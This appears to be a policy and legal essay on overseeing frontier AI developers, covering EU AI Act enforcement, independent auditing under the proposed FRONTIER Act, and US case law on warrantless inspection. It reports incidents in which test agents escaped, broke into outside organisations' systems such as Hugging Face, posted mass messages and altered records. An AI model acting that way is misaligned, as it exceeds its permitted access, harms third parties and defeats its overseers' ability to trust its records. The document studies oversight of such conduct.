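By mid-October the inquiry had narrowed. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging that the documents they had supplied voluntarily were insufficient. The requests concerned the Hugging Face break-in and tests in which an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

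In response to the answers, the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their safety practices, Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The last replies arrived on 24 November, according to AI Founders' *Brusel jde po OpenAI a Anthropicu* (2026), more than four months after the attack on Hugging Face.

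A developer should be able to count its own incidents, but officials can't tell from reading a company's account whether it is complete. This may be the best argument for letting them demand more than documents. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 past evaluations and found six runs, in three incidents, in which its models had got into other organisations' systems. AI Founders also reports that OpenAI had notified the Commission about agents that posted some 18,000 messages on a German developers' wiki in May. But *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) explains that the Commission has admitted OpenAI did not report another incident that month, involving the software repository RubyGems.

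The Commission does not seem to have evaluated any model under Article 92 yet. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that it was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps for that month or January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). That means it had not begun evaluating either company's models, and there is no public sign of an evaluation elsewhere. The Commission doesn't need to open proceedings before evaluating a model, so it could have started an evaluation in August if it had the grounds and the staff.

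### Whether the Act covers internal testing

A harder problem for the Commission than slow replies may be that the Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before the company puts it on the market or into service. OpenAI and Anthropic were both running tests when their agents escaped. AI Founders reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews the Act very clearly doesn't cover this kind of activity.

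A Commission official gave Euronews a narrower reading, in which the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could do so once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission thinks OpenAI's agents met that condition because Hugging Face serves developers across Europe. It has compared the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison works better as a policy argument than as a legal one. Placing a model on the market means supplying it to others for distribution or use, and OpenAI didn't supply its research model to Hugging Face. The exclusion for testing has an exception for tests "in real world conditions", but the Act's definition of that phrase is written for a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody at OpenAI planned this one. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that the Act is product legislation,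 built around concepts such as placing on the market, and that using its powers on unreleased models raises "complex interpretive questions".

The Commission has a stronger argument in Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. Including development would make little sense if the duty began only at release. The Commission told Soares that the obligations apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. People familiar with the case similarly suggested to Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

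This works best for a model that the company later sells, because the company then clearly becomes its provider. It works less well for the research model that OpenAI never intended to release, which was behind most of the Hugging Face attack. But GPT-5.6 Sol ran about 5 percent of the agents. US officials had approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6 on 8 July, three days before the break-in. If the model was on sale in the EU by then, the exclusion for testing before release would no longer cover OpenAI's tests of it. The Commission may therefore have its clearest case over GPT-5.6 Sol, despite that model's small part in the attack.

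If the courts read the exclusion broadly, a developer could avoid Article 92 by keeping its most capable model for internal use.

### Objections and replies

The companies have said little in public. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately answer Euractiv's questions about the August requests, and outside lawyers have made most of the argument about testing. Meta objected earlier that the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, went well beyond the law. The Commission replies that companies may comply in other ways, but those that don't sign should expect more requests for information.

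When a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents in September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier spoke more bluntly: "It is high time for these providers to get their house in order" (quoted by Cornelißen, 2026, in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. His remarks answer the complaint that Brussels is overreacting, but they leave open whether the Act covers the tests.

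Security is another likely objection to any demand for weights. The Commission has asked developers how they prevent theft of their models, and if it took a copy, it would have to explain how it would keep that copy secure.

Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil society group, warned in Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) that enforcement "should not be headline-driven" and should also cover threats to fundamental rights. Her warning is fair given how few evaluators the AI Office has, but it would be strange for the office to ignore an actual break-in.

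Others think the Commission is too cautious. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a company threatened with a market restriction can say it has shut down the model and is using a different one. Martino Lena argues that even with full access, officials would be judging companies against standards the companies partly set themselves. For example, when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, it counted refusals as successes because it assumed the model was capable but unwilling. OpenAI's choice was cautious and disclosed, but another developer might count refusals as failures, which would make its model look safer. Officials would need to know about such choices before comparing results.

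Hungary has proposed placing EU teams inside the labs. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society, Pour Demain and others instead urge the Commission to use all the powers it already has, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to verify the computing power and test results that companies report, because the Act's most demanding duties rest on the companies' own declarations. Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for this supervision by 2030. Until the Commission has recruited them, it will have to rely on outside experts for much of the checking.

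## The case for independent auditors instead of government inspectors

The European Commission chooses its outside experts, and they report to it. Supporters of independent auditing want to keep officials further from the models. They propose a law requiring each frontier developer to open its internals to qualified private auditors, who would report their conclusions to the government and the public, so officials would not need to see the weights.

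One argument for independent auditors is that few people know how to test a frontier model well, and governments struggle to hire them. Another is timing. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, by the evaluation group Apollo Research (2026), points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees. It hopes to do this work itself, but its point about timing is correct.

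Supporters also distrust the government. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which appears to be CAISI under a new name, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre is meant to be independent. After the action against Anthropic in June, a developer might reasonably prefer to show its logs to an auditor who doesn't answer to the President.

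### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues give the fullest account of how such audits could work. They want auditors to check a company's safety and security claims against what it does, and to look at the whole organisation, including models it uses only internally, instead of one model at a time.

The proposal defines four "AI Assurance Levels", which grade audits by how much the auditor must take on trust. At the first level, which Brundage and colleagues considered the best current practice in January 2026, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and their conclusions are mostly limited to a particular system. The second level requires auditors to use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and cover risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term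 goal for the leading developers.

Auditors at the third and fourth levels would rely even less on trust, but only those at the fourth could rule out that the company had deceived them about something important. Neither level is feasible yet.

The access an auditor needs grows with the level and scope of the audit. It can include model internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates its computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. A company could show its most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or have an AI tool summarise it for the auditors.

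An audit at the second level could therefore show that a company had been careless, but might not catch one that was determined to lie. Government inspectors would face the same technical limits, though they could threaten to prosecute anyone who lied to them.

Brundage and colleagues mostly propose to spread audits through incentives, such as making them a condition of government contracts. A bill in Congress would make audits compulsory.

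### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July as H.R. 9925. It had five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its text comes from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). Congress does not appear to have acted on the bill since.

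The bill covers models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Its heavier duties depend on a developer's revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

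| | Annual audit | Licensed verification |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending |
| What it checks | Whether the company follows its own published safety framework | Whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough |
| How often | Once a year | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |
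| Security conditions the company may set | Limits on taking notes, copying or removing material; review on its premises; confidentiality | Reasonable measures, narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and business information |

The largest developers would need both an annual audit and an assessment by a licensed verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation. The audit is the easier test because a company could pass by following a weak framework, although the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks. The verifier has the much harder job of judging whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. This requirement applies to models used internally as well as those on sale, so OpenAI's unreleased research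 model would have been covered if it met the computing threshold.

Auditors and verifiers are entitled to the records, staff, systems and other information "reasonably necessary" for their work. The bill does not specify whether that includes weights, and it mentions auditors' access to weights only in a clause that stops states from requiring it. A verifier that wanted to fine-tune a model to look for hidden abilities would have to argue that this was necessary, and the company would probably disagree.

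The security conditions would let a company keep its weights on its own systems, which removes much of the danger of the government holding a copy. But an auditor who can't take notes will find it hard to support a critical finding. Auditors must at least report any material limit on their access, so readers know what the auditors could not check.

The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, even without suspecting the company of wrongdoing, to validate earlier findings, check that the company had fixed a problem, or follow up a serious incident.

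### Emergency orders

If a verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use.

A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. The company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding. A company can ask for a hearing on a provisional order and is entitled to a decision within 30 days. It cannot challenge the provisional order in court until there is a final order, except on constitutional grounds.

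These orders can stop a model but don't let officials inspect it, so the Secretary would depend heavily on the verifier's evidence. The orders would also become the only way for the federal government, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill had been law in June, the Commerce Department could not lawfully have used an export-control letter against Anthropic for that purpose, though it might still have given a different reason for the letter.

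### Who gets the full report

The claim that officials would see conclusions and not internals is doubtful for the annual audit and wrong for licensed verification.

Section 4 of the bill requires the developer to publish its annual audit report "with appropriate redactions" and to send the redacted version to the Under Secretary, the Attorney General and any state attorneys general who have opted in. Another clause lets the Under Secretary and the Attorney General request the report, but only in redacted form. Subsection (f), however, requires a developer that redacts any report it publishes under section 4 to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. Read literally, that includes the audit report.

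A developer would argue that the specific clauses about audits override the general one about publications. The *Section-by-Section Summary* on Trahan's website supports this reading because it describes officials receiving the redacted audit report and does not mention a full one. The developer could add that the request clause would be pointless if the Under Secretary already had the full report. But the clause is redundant on either reading, because both officials already receive the redacted version. The literal reading, in which the Under Secretary gets the full report but the Attorney General does not, therefore seems slightly better, though Congress could settle the question with one sentence.

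The rules for licensed verifiers are clearer and go further. The verifier sends each report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company can't edit it first. The company and the verifier must also give the Under Secretary and the Attorney General the unredacted report "and supporting materials upon request".

The bill doesn't define supporting materials, which could easily include transcripts, internal test results and recorded activations. The term is less likely to cover the weights themselves, especially if the verifier had only run the model on the company's machines, but the company also has a duty to provide materials. Officials could get some internals from the largest developers more easily than with a subpoena, because they don't have to give a reason for a request, while a subpoena has to be relevant to an investigation.

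### What states require

The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning audits, transparency or incident reports about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets.

California does not require an audit. Under SB 53, a large developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and disclose how much outside evaluators took part in assessing each new frontier model. A developer that used none could say so and still comply. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law. The federal bill would be considerably stricter on audits than California's law, but it would also prevent states from requiring a tougher audit or access to weights to carry one out.

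### The dispute over publication

Disputes over redaction have already arisen in voluntary reviews. In September 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed editorial independence days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that people working inside one company could carry its secrets to another.

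This lasted until at least 5 October, according to two people familiar with the talks (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decided what to publish, though it kept a right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, and that reviewers could disclose large cuts.

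On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators would see that material and share evidence and conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions.

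Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that under earlier terms Anthropic could have blocked a METR review altogether. Anthropic redacted nothing from that review, but the review drew only on the company's internal risk report.

The new terms let METR see much more, but the public saw less of the evidence behind its findings. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

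That last admission weakens the case for having the government rely on conclusions alone. An official could reasonably trust a competent auditor's summary if the evidence pointed clearly one way, but when experts who have seen all of it remain unsure, the official needs to know the other interpretations. The FRONTIER Act deals with this by giving officials the full reports of licensed verifiers, which makes the scheme more useful but less able to keep internals away from the government.

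METR reached at least one conclusion that Anthropic may not have welcomed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. No law prevents a company from narrowing such a pledge, which is a good reason to put auditors' access into a statute.

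In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) raises the more basic worry that people are talking about verification and auditing before the science can support them. Cotra took part in METR's investigation at OpenAI but wrote the piece in a personal capacity. Companies don't yet make standardised claims about loss of control that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. Financial auditors can check accounts against accounting rules, but AI auditors have no comparable rules for judging whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so two honest firms could reach opposite answers. Cotra fears that safety standards won't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement.

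### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

An auditor that depends on a company's fees has a reason to avoid upsetting it. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002) that most of the resulting bias is unconscious, so honest auditors can be biased too.

The best evidence comes from a field experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the firms that checked their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck a sample of their readings. In the second year, the researchers also paid these auditors for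 accuracy. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed.

AI companies currently choose and often pay their evaluators. In September, Anthropic hired the consultancy Accenture to evaluate its models through Accenture's AI business, Faculty. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It also acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses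 use AI, so it has reasons beyond the evaluation fee to stay on good terms with a leading developer.

The FRONTIER Act contains some safeguards. An annual auditor and a developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. Licensed verifiers must show that they are independent of the AI industry and disclose their funding sources. A verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had warned of the problem and recommended an adequate fix. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether verifiers were really independent.

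The developer would still choose its verifier. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. The bill leaves most of this to regulations and does not require random assignment or a central fund. Its nearest equivalent to the rechecks in Gujarat is the Under Secretary's power to order another assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings. Making some of these rechecks routine would be worthwhile.

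The bill also protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. Few firms might accept the work without some protection, but this much protection removes one of the main reasons for auditors to be careful.

Brundage and colleagues would also create a non-profit body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one Congress set up for accountants in 2002 after Enron's collapse. The bill instead gives that job to the Under Secretary, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint. An administration that wanted to punish a developer could threaten the licence of the developer's verifier, so private auditing would reduce political influence without removing it.

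Qualified auditors are also scarce. Strict independence rules might exclude many people who know what to look for, but Olson (2026) observes in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that few people trust safety advocates from deep inside the industry.

Auditors can also have security problems. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody got sensitive information, but described both incidents as near misses. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would have to keep the materials behind each report for at least five years, which would give attackers another target.

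### When a private audit becomes a government search

Hiring private auditors may not avoid the Fourth Amendment. The Amendment doesn't apply to a private company that searches on its own initiative, but it can apply when the government is behind the search.

In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), railway unions challenged federal rules on testing workers for alcohol and drugs. The rules required railways to test workers after serious accidents and allowed them to test workers who had broken certain safety rules. The Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment covered even the optional tests, because the government had removed legal obstacles to them, made clear that it wanted them, and claimed a right to some of the results.

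A compulsory AI audit looks more like government action than those optional tests do, because the bill would require the audit, set up licensing for the verifiers and have their reports sent to officials. Lu's argument that a law can turn cloud providers into government agents applies here too.

There is a good argument that requiring developers to hire independent auditors is not a government search. Public companies have long had to hire outside accountants, and courts have not generally treated those audits as government searches. The developer also chooses its auditor and can set security conditions. This argument may be enough for an ordinary compliance audit, but it is less convincing when officials can obtain the auditor's supporting materials without giving a reason.

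Even if a court treated the audits as searches, developers might not win. In *Skinner*, the Supreme Court upheld drug and alcohol tests of railway workers without requiring warrants or suspicion of individual workers, because the tests' purpose was railway safety rather than ordinary law enforcement. The Court also noted that the rules left little discretion over whom to test, and that railway workers expected less privacy because their industry was heavily regulated. An audit that every large developer must have each year leaves similarly little discretion over whom to audit. But an auditor has wide discretion over what to examine, and AI developers don't have the railways' long history of regulation.

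The bill's penalties are easier to attack. A company that refuses a verifier access faces up to $1 million per violation per day, and the bill provides no way for a neutral person to review the request first. The government would have to sue to collect the money, but the potential penalty would already be growing. Like Camara, a developer that thought a request for its weights went too far could challenge it only by refusing and risking punishment. Letting an administrative law judge hear objections before any penalty starts to run would probably solve this, though it would add some delay.

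## The case for standing access without suspicion

Supporters of standing access want government inspectors to be able to visit a frontier developer and read its internal records at any time, even without suspecting it of wrongdoing. Bank examiners and inspectors of nuclear plants and mines already work this way. The FRONTIER Act would let each developer choose the firm that examines it, but under standing access the government would choose.

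The main argument is that some dangers show no outward sign until they cause harm. The early signs of the Hugging Face break-in, for example, were visible only inside OpenAI. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, expect that if models develop dangerous properties, they will probably do so during training, before any customer uses them. They take no position on inspections, but they suggest that regulation's main task, at least for now, is to help officials and the public understand the risks, which is hard to do from outside a company.

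Inspection may also change how a company behaves between visits, because staff who don't know when an inspector will come have a reason to keep their logs complete all year. There is some evidence that inspections help even without prior suspicion. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) found that injury rates fell by 9.4 percent at workplaces that California's workplace safety agency inspected at random, compared with similar ones. The study measured the effect of having an inspection, not of expecting one, and injuries are much easier to count than near misses in an AI lab.

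Inspecting every company also avoids implying that any of them has done something wrong. When an agency inspects only on suspicion, news of an inspection can damage a company's reputation before anyone has found a problem. Inspecting every frontier developer would be practical, because the United States has only five to ten of them by Ball and Ramakrishnan's count.

Standing access also lets inspectors learn how a developer's systems normally work before they have to investigate an incident. METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI to do both. An inspector who had spent the spring there would have had a better idea of which alerts were routine.

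### Inspectors in banks, power plants and mines

Federal law already provides for inspection without suspicion in several industries. The table compares three of them.

| | National banks | Nuclear power plants | Mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | National Bank Act and Federal Deposit Insurance Act | Atomic Energy Act and Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules | Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 |
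| Frequency | A full on-site examination every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks in good condition | Resident inspectors work at the plant all year | At least four visits a year underground and two at surface mines |
| What inspectors can see | "All the affairs of the bank"; they can also question staff under oath | The plant, its records and its activities, with the same access as a regular employee | Any part of the mine, to check it against published safety standards |
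| What they may not do | Disclose borrowers' names without permission, or take most kinds of loan from a bank they examine | Operate the reactor, or ignore the plant's security and radiation rules | Force their way in if the operator refuses |

Nuclear plant inspection is the closest model for standing access to an AI laboratory. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules require the operator to give resident inspectors an office and immediate access to the plant, and forbid staff to warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. The AI equivalent would be an official with a staff badge who could read the same alerts and test results as the company's safety team. METR now has similar access at Anthropic, but at the company's invitation.

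Banking is closer in subject matter, because examiners spend much of their time reviewing records and assessing managers' judgement. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite financial services as a field where American law often regulates the company rather than each product, since risky products change quickly. But banks get benefits in return for accepting examiners, including deposit insurance. A frontier developer needs no federal licence to train a model, so Congress would be imposing inspections on companies that had not asked for special permission.

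Some inspection laws put certain records off limits. Federal inspectors of drug factories, for example, can see manufacturing records but not pricing data or some research data. AI developers would want a similar exclusion for research. Granting it in full would defeat much of the purpose of inspection, because inspectors would rely on research records to learn about models still in training.

### The four Supreme Court cases

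The Supreme Court's rule on closely regulated industries began with *Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States* (1970), a case the government lost. Federal agents had broken into a caterer's locked liquor storeroom without a warrant. The Court accepted that Congress had broad power to design inspections for the liquor trade, which had a long history of close supervision. But Congress had set a fine for dealers who refused entry and had not authorised agents to break in, so the search was unlawful.

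Two years later, in *United States v. Biswell* (1972), the Court approved the inspection of a pawnshop whose owner held a federal licence to sell sporting guns. Federal gun control had a shorter history than liquor regulation, so the Court relied more on the dealer's choice to take a licence knowing that officials would inspect his records, guns and ammunition. The Court also thought inspections had to be unannounced, and perhaps frequent, to be a credible deterrent.

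In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the Supreme Court held that a federal inspector didn't need a warrant to inspect a Wisconsin stone quarry. He had come to check whether the company had fixed 25 violations from an earlier visit, and its president had told him to get a warrant. The statute set how often inspectors must come, and the company could learn from published standards what they would look for, so a warrant would have added little protection. If a company refused entry, the government had to ask a court for an order, and at the hearing the company could ask the court to protect its trade secrets.

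The inspectors in *New York v. Burger* (1987) were police. At about noon on 17 November 1982, five plainclothes officers entered Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn and asked for his licence and his record of vehicles. He had neither. They checked the identification numbers of several vehicles and parts against a police computer, found that he had stolen goods in the yard, and arrested him. The trial record did not make clear why they had chosen his yard that day. The Court upheld the search anyway, by six votes to three, and set three conditions for inspecting a closely regulated business without a warrant:

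- the government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business;
- warrantless inspections must be necessary for the regulation to work;
- the law must be an adequate substitute for a warrant, which means telling owners to expect inspections and limiting their time, place and scope.

### Whether a young industry can qualify

These conditions matter only if frontier AI counts as closely regulated. Being a young industry would not disqualify it. American quarries are as old as the country, but federal safety rules did not cover them until 1966, and the Court in *Dewey* still allowed warrantless inspections. It reasoned that an age requirement would produce absurd results, because officials could never inspect a new and dangerous industry, such as nuclear power, without a warrant. In *Marshall v. Sink*, an appeals court had likewise refused to exempt a small mine that had been free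 of federal regulation until 1969.

The nuclear example gives limited support to the case for standing access. Nuclear power grew out of a government programme, and commercial operators have needed licences from the start, whereas AI companies have built frontier models for years with very little federal supervision. Justice Stewart, the only justice who would have ruled for the quarry, thought this kind of difference was decisive. In his view, a gun dealer accepts inspection by entering a regulated trade, but a quarry owner has accepted nothing if Congress starts regulating after the quarry opens. OpenAI and Anthropic would be in the quarry owner's position. But the quarry owner lost, so a new statute can cover companies already in business.

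It is less clear how much regulation the statute would need to contain. New York required junkyards like Burger's to register, pay a fee, keep a record book and display their registration numbers. The majority found this sufficient, partly because it saw the trade as a new branch of the old secondhand business. Justice Brennan replied in dissent that New York City placed similar or heavier requirements on bowling alleys, locksmiths and coffeehouses. He added that treating the inspections themselves as proof of close regulation would be "obvious bootstrapping".

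The Court moved towards Brennan's position in *Patel*, when it refused to add hotels to the list. A law that only gave officials access to AI developers would therefore be vulnerable. Congress could strengthen it by setting rules on how developers must secure their weights, test their models and record incidents. Inspectors would then check compliance with known standards, as they do in mines. Federal law has no such standards for frontier AI yet, and California's law largely leaves developers to write their own.

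A state's own constitution may be a further obstacle. After *Burger*, New York's highest court rejected the closely regulated exception on state constitutional grounds in *People v. Scott* (1992). New York officials would therefore struggle to rely on the exception to inspect an AI developer without a warrant.

### Burger's three conditions applied to frontier AI

The government could probably show a substantial interest. Reducing car theft was enough in *Burger*, and stopping AI agents from breaking into other companies' systems is at least as important. Developers could reply that the earlier cases involved much better evidence of harm. Owners in New York State reported more than 130,000 cars stolen in 1976, and the Court in *Dewey* described mining's "notorious history of serious accidents". The evidence for frontier AI consists of a few known break-ins and many forecasts. But the test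 in *Burger* is whether the government's aim is important, and a court would hesitate to tell Congress to wait for a disaster. The government's argument would be weaker if inspectors could enter for vaguer purposes, such as protecting jobs.

It is harder to show that inspections without a warrant are necessary. In *Dewey*, Congress had feared that mine operators would hide hazards if warned of a visit, and in *Burger* the Court noted that stolen cars often pass through a junkyard quickly. AI evidence can disappear even faster. A developer can delete a log or substitute a different version of a model within minutes, and OpenAI's agents altered some records themselves. But a judge can issue a warrant without telling the company, as Stewart pointed out in *Dewey*, so an AI developer could reasonably ask why an agency needs to inspect without one.

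Supporters have a stronger case for waiving warrants for resident inspectors than for surprise visits. Someone who works in the building every day can't get a warrant for each log they open. A judge could issue one warrant for the whole year, but it would protect the company no better than a well-drafted statute. The mining law is a partial precedent because it requires inspectors to return to mines that produce explosive gases, with visits at irregular intervals of 5, 10 or 15 days.

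Whether a law was an adequate substitute for a warrant would depend on how it was drafted. New York's junkyard statute set the limits in a few lines. Officials could come during business hours and inspect the records, along with the vehicles and parts that the records had to cover. A law on AI inspections would need to be much more detailed, specifying which systems an inspector could open and whether the inspector could query a model, fine-tune it or only read about it.

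Developers could also argue that AI inspections differ from the searches in the four cases, where officials mainly inspected goods, workplaces and records that the law required the business to keep. An AI inspector would probably also want to read researchers' messages and plans, which is more like searching an office. *Marshall v. Sink* gives this argument some support, because the court distinguished a routine mine inspection from an earlier case in which officials had seized papers from a company's office during a criminal investigation.

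In *Burger*, the Court held that an inspection remains lawful if officials happen to find evidence of a crime, and it saw no problem with police doing the inspecting. An engineer might therefore be more guarded with a resident inspector than with METR. A legislature could reduce this problem by limiting what inspectors may pass to prosecutors, though it would be hard to justify withholding evidence of serious crimes that hurt other people.

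A court would probably uphold regular access to safety records and test results under a detailed law that also regulated how developers work. It would be much more skeptical of a general power to inspect anything at any time.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). It would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as the FRONTIER Act. Developers would have to take part and give the Energy Secretary any material the programme needed, which could include a model's code, training data and weights. The Secretary could demand this material without suspecting the developer of wrongdoing or getting a judge's approval.

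A developer that refused could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The department would run classified tests, including attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and send the developer a report. The Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight to Congress within 360 days of the law's enactment. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

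MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) is a favourable review of the bill from a research institute that campaigns against building superintelligence. It gives its author's personal view that the government needs this information before a model's release to know what companies are building. The review criticises the bill for not requiring disclosure before a company starts training a model or uses it internally.

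That criticism is correct about automatic disclosure, but the Secretary can request more than the review implies. A developer must respond to a request whether or not it has released the model, and the bill counts a company as a developer once it has taken steps to start a training run, so the Secretary could probably request the weights of an internal model once its training had passed the threshold. The definition also requires that the model be "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", and OpenAI might argue that this excludes a research model it never intended to release.

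The bill would have trouble meeting *Burger*'s third condition because it sets no schedule for requests and no limits on how officials may copy or store weights. Requests must be necessary for the programme, but the programme covers a very wide range of risks, from loss of control to harm to "healthy labor markets". The government might defend the bill as a subpoena power, since it requires companies to deliver material and does not let officials enter their premises. But a company can normally have a subpoena reviewed before it faces a penalty, and the bill provides no such review.

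The mining law shows how Congress could fix this. In *Dewey*, the agency proposed a $1,000 penalty against the company for refusing entry, but the company could contest it before an administrative law judge and then appeal.

### Supervision, and proposals outside the United States

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is mainly about obtaining material for tests. Peter Wills, a legal scholar, argued in 2025 for regulatory supervision of frontier developers. Bank supervisors keep in regular contact with companies, see information that the public can't, and press managers to fix problems before they become violations. This approach would suit a field where nobody yet knows how to write precise safety rules. But supervisors need discretion to respond to problems the legislature didn't foresee, while *Burger* requires the law to limit what inspectors do.

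Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for some form of compulsory testing in September 2026, along with a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Testing does not have to involve a permanent inspector, but Hungary has gone further.

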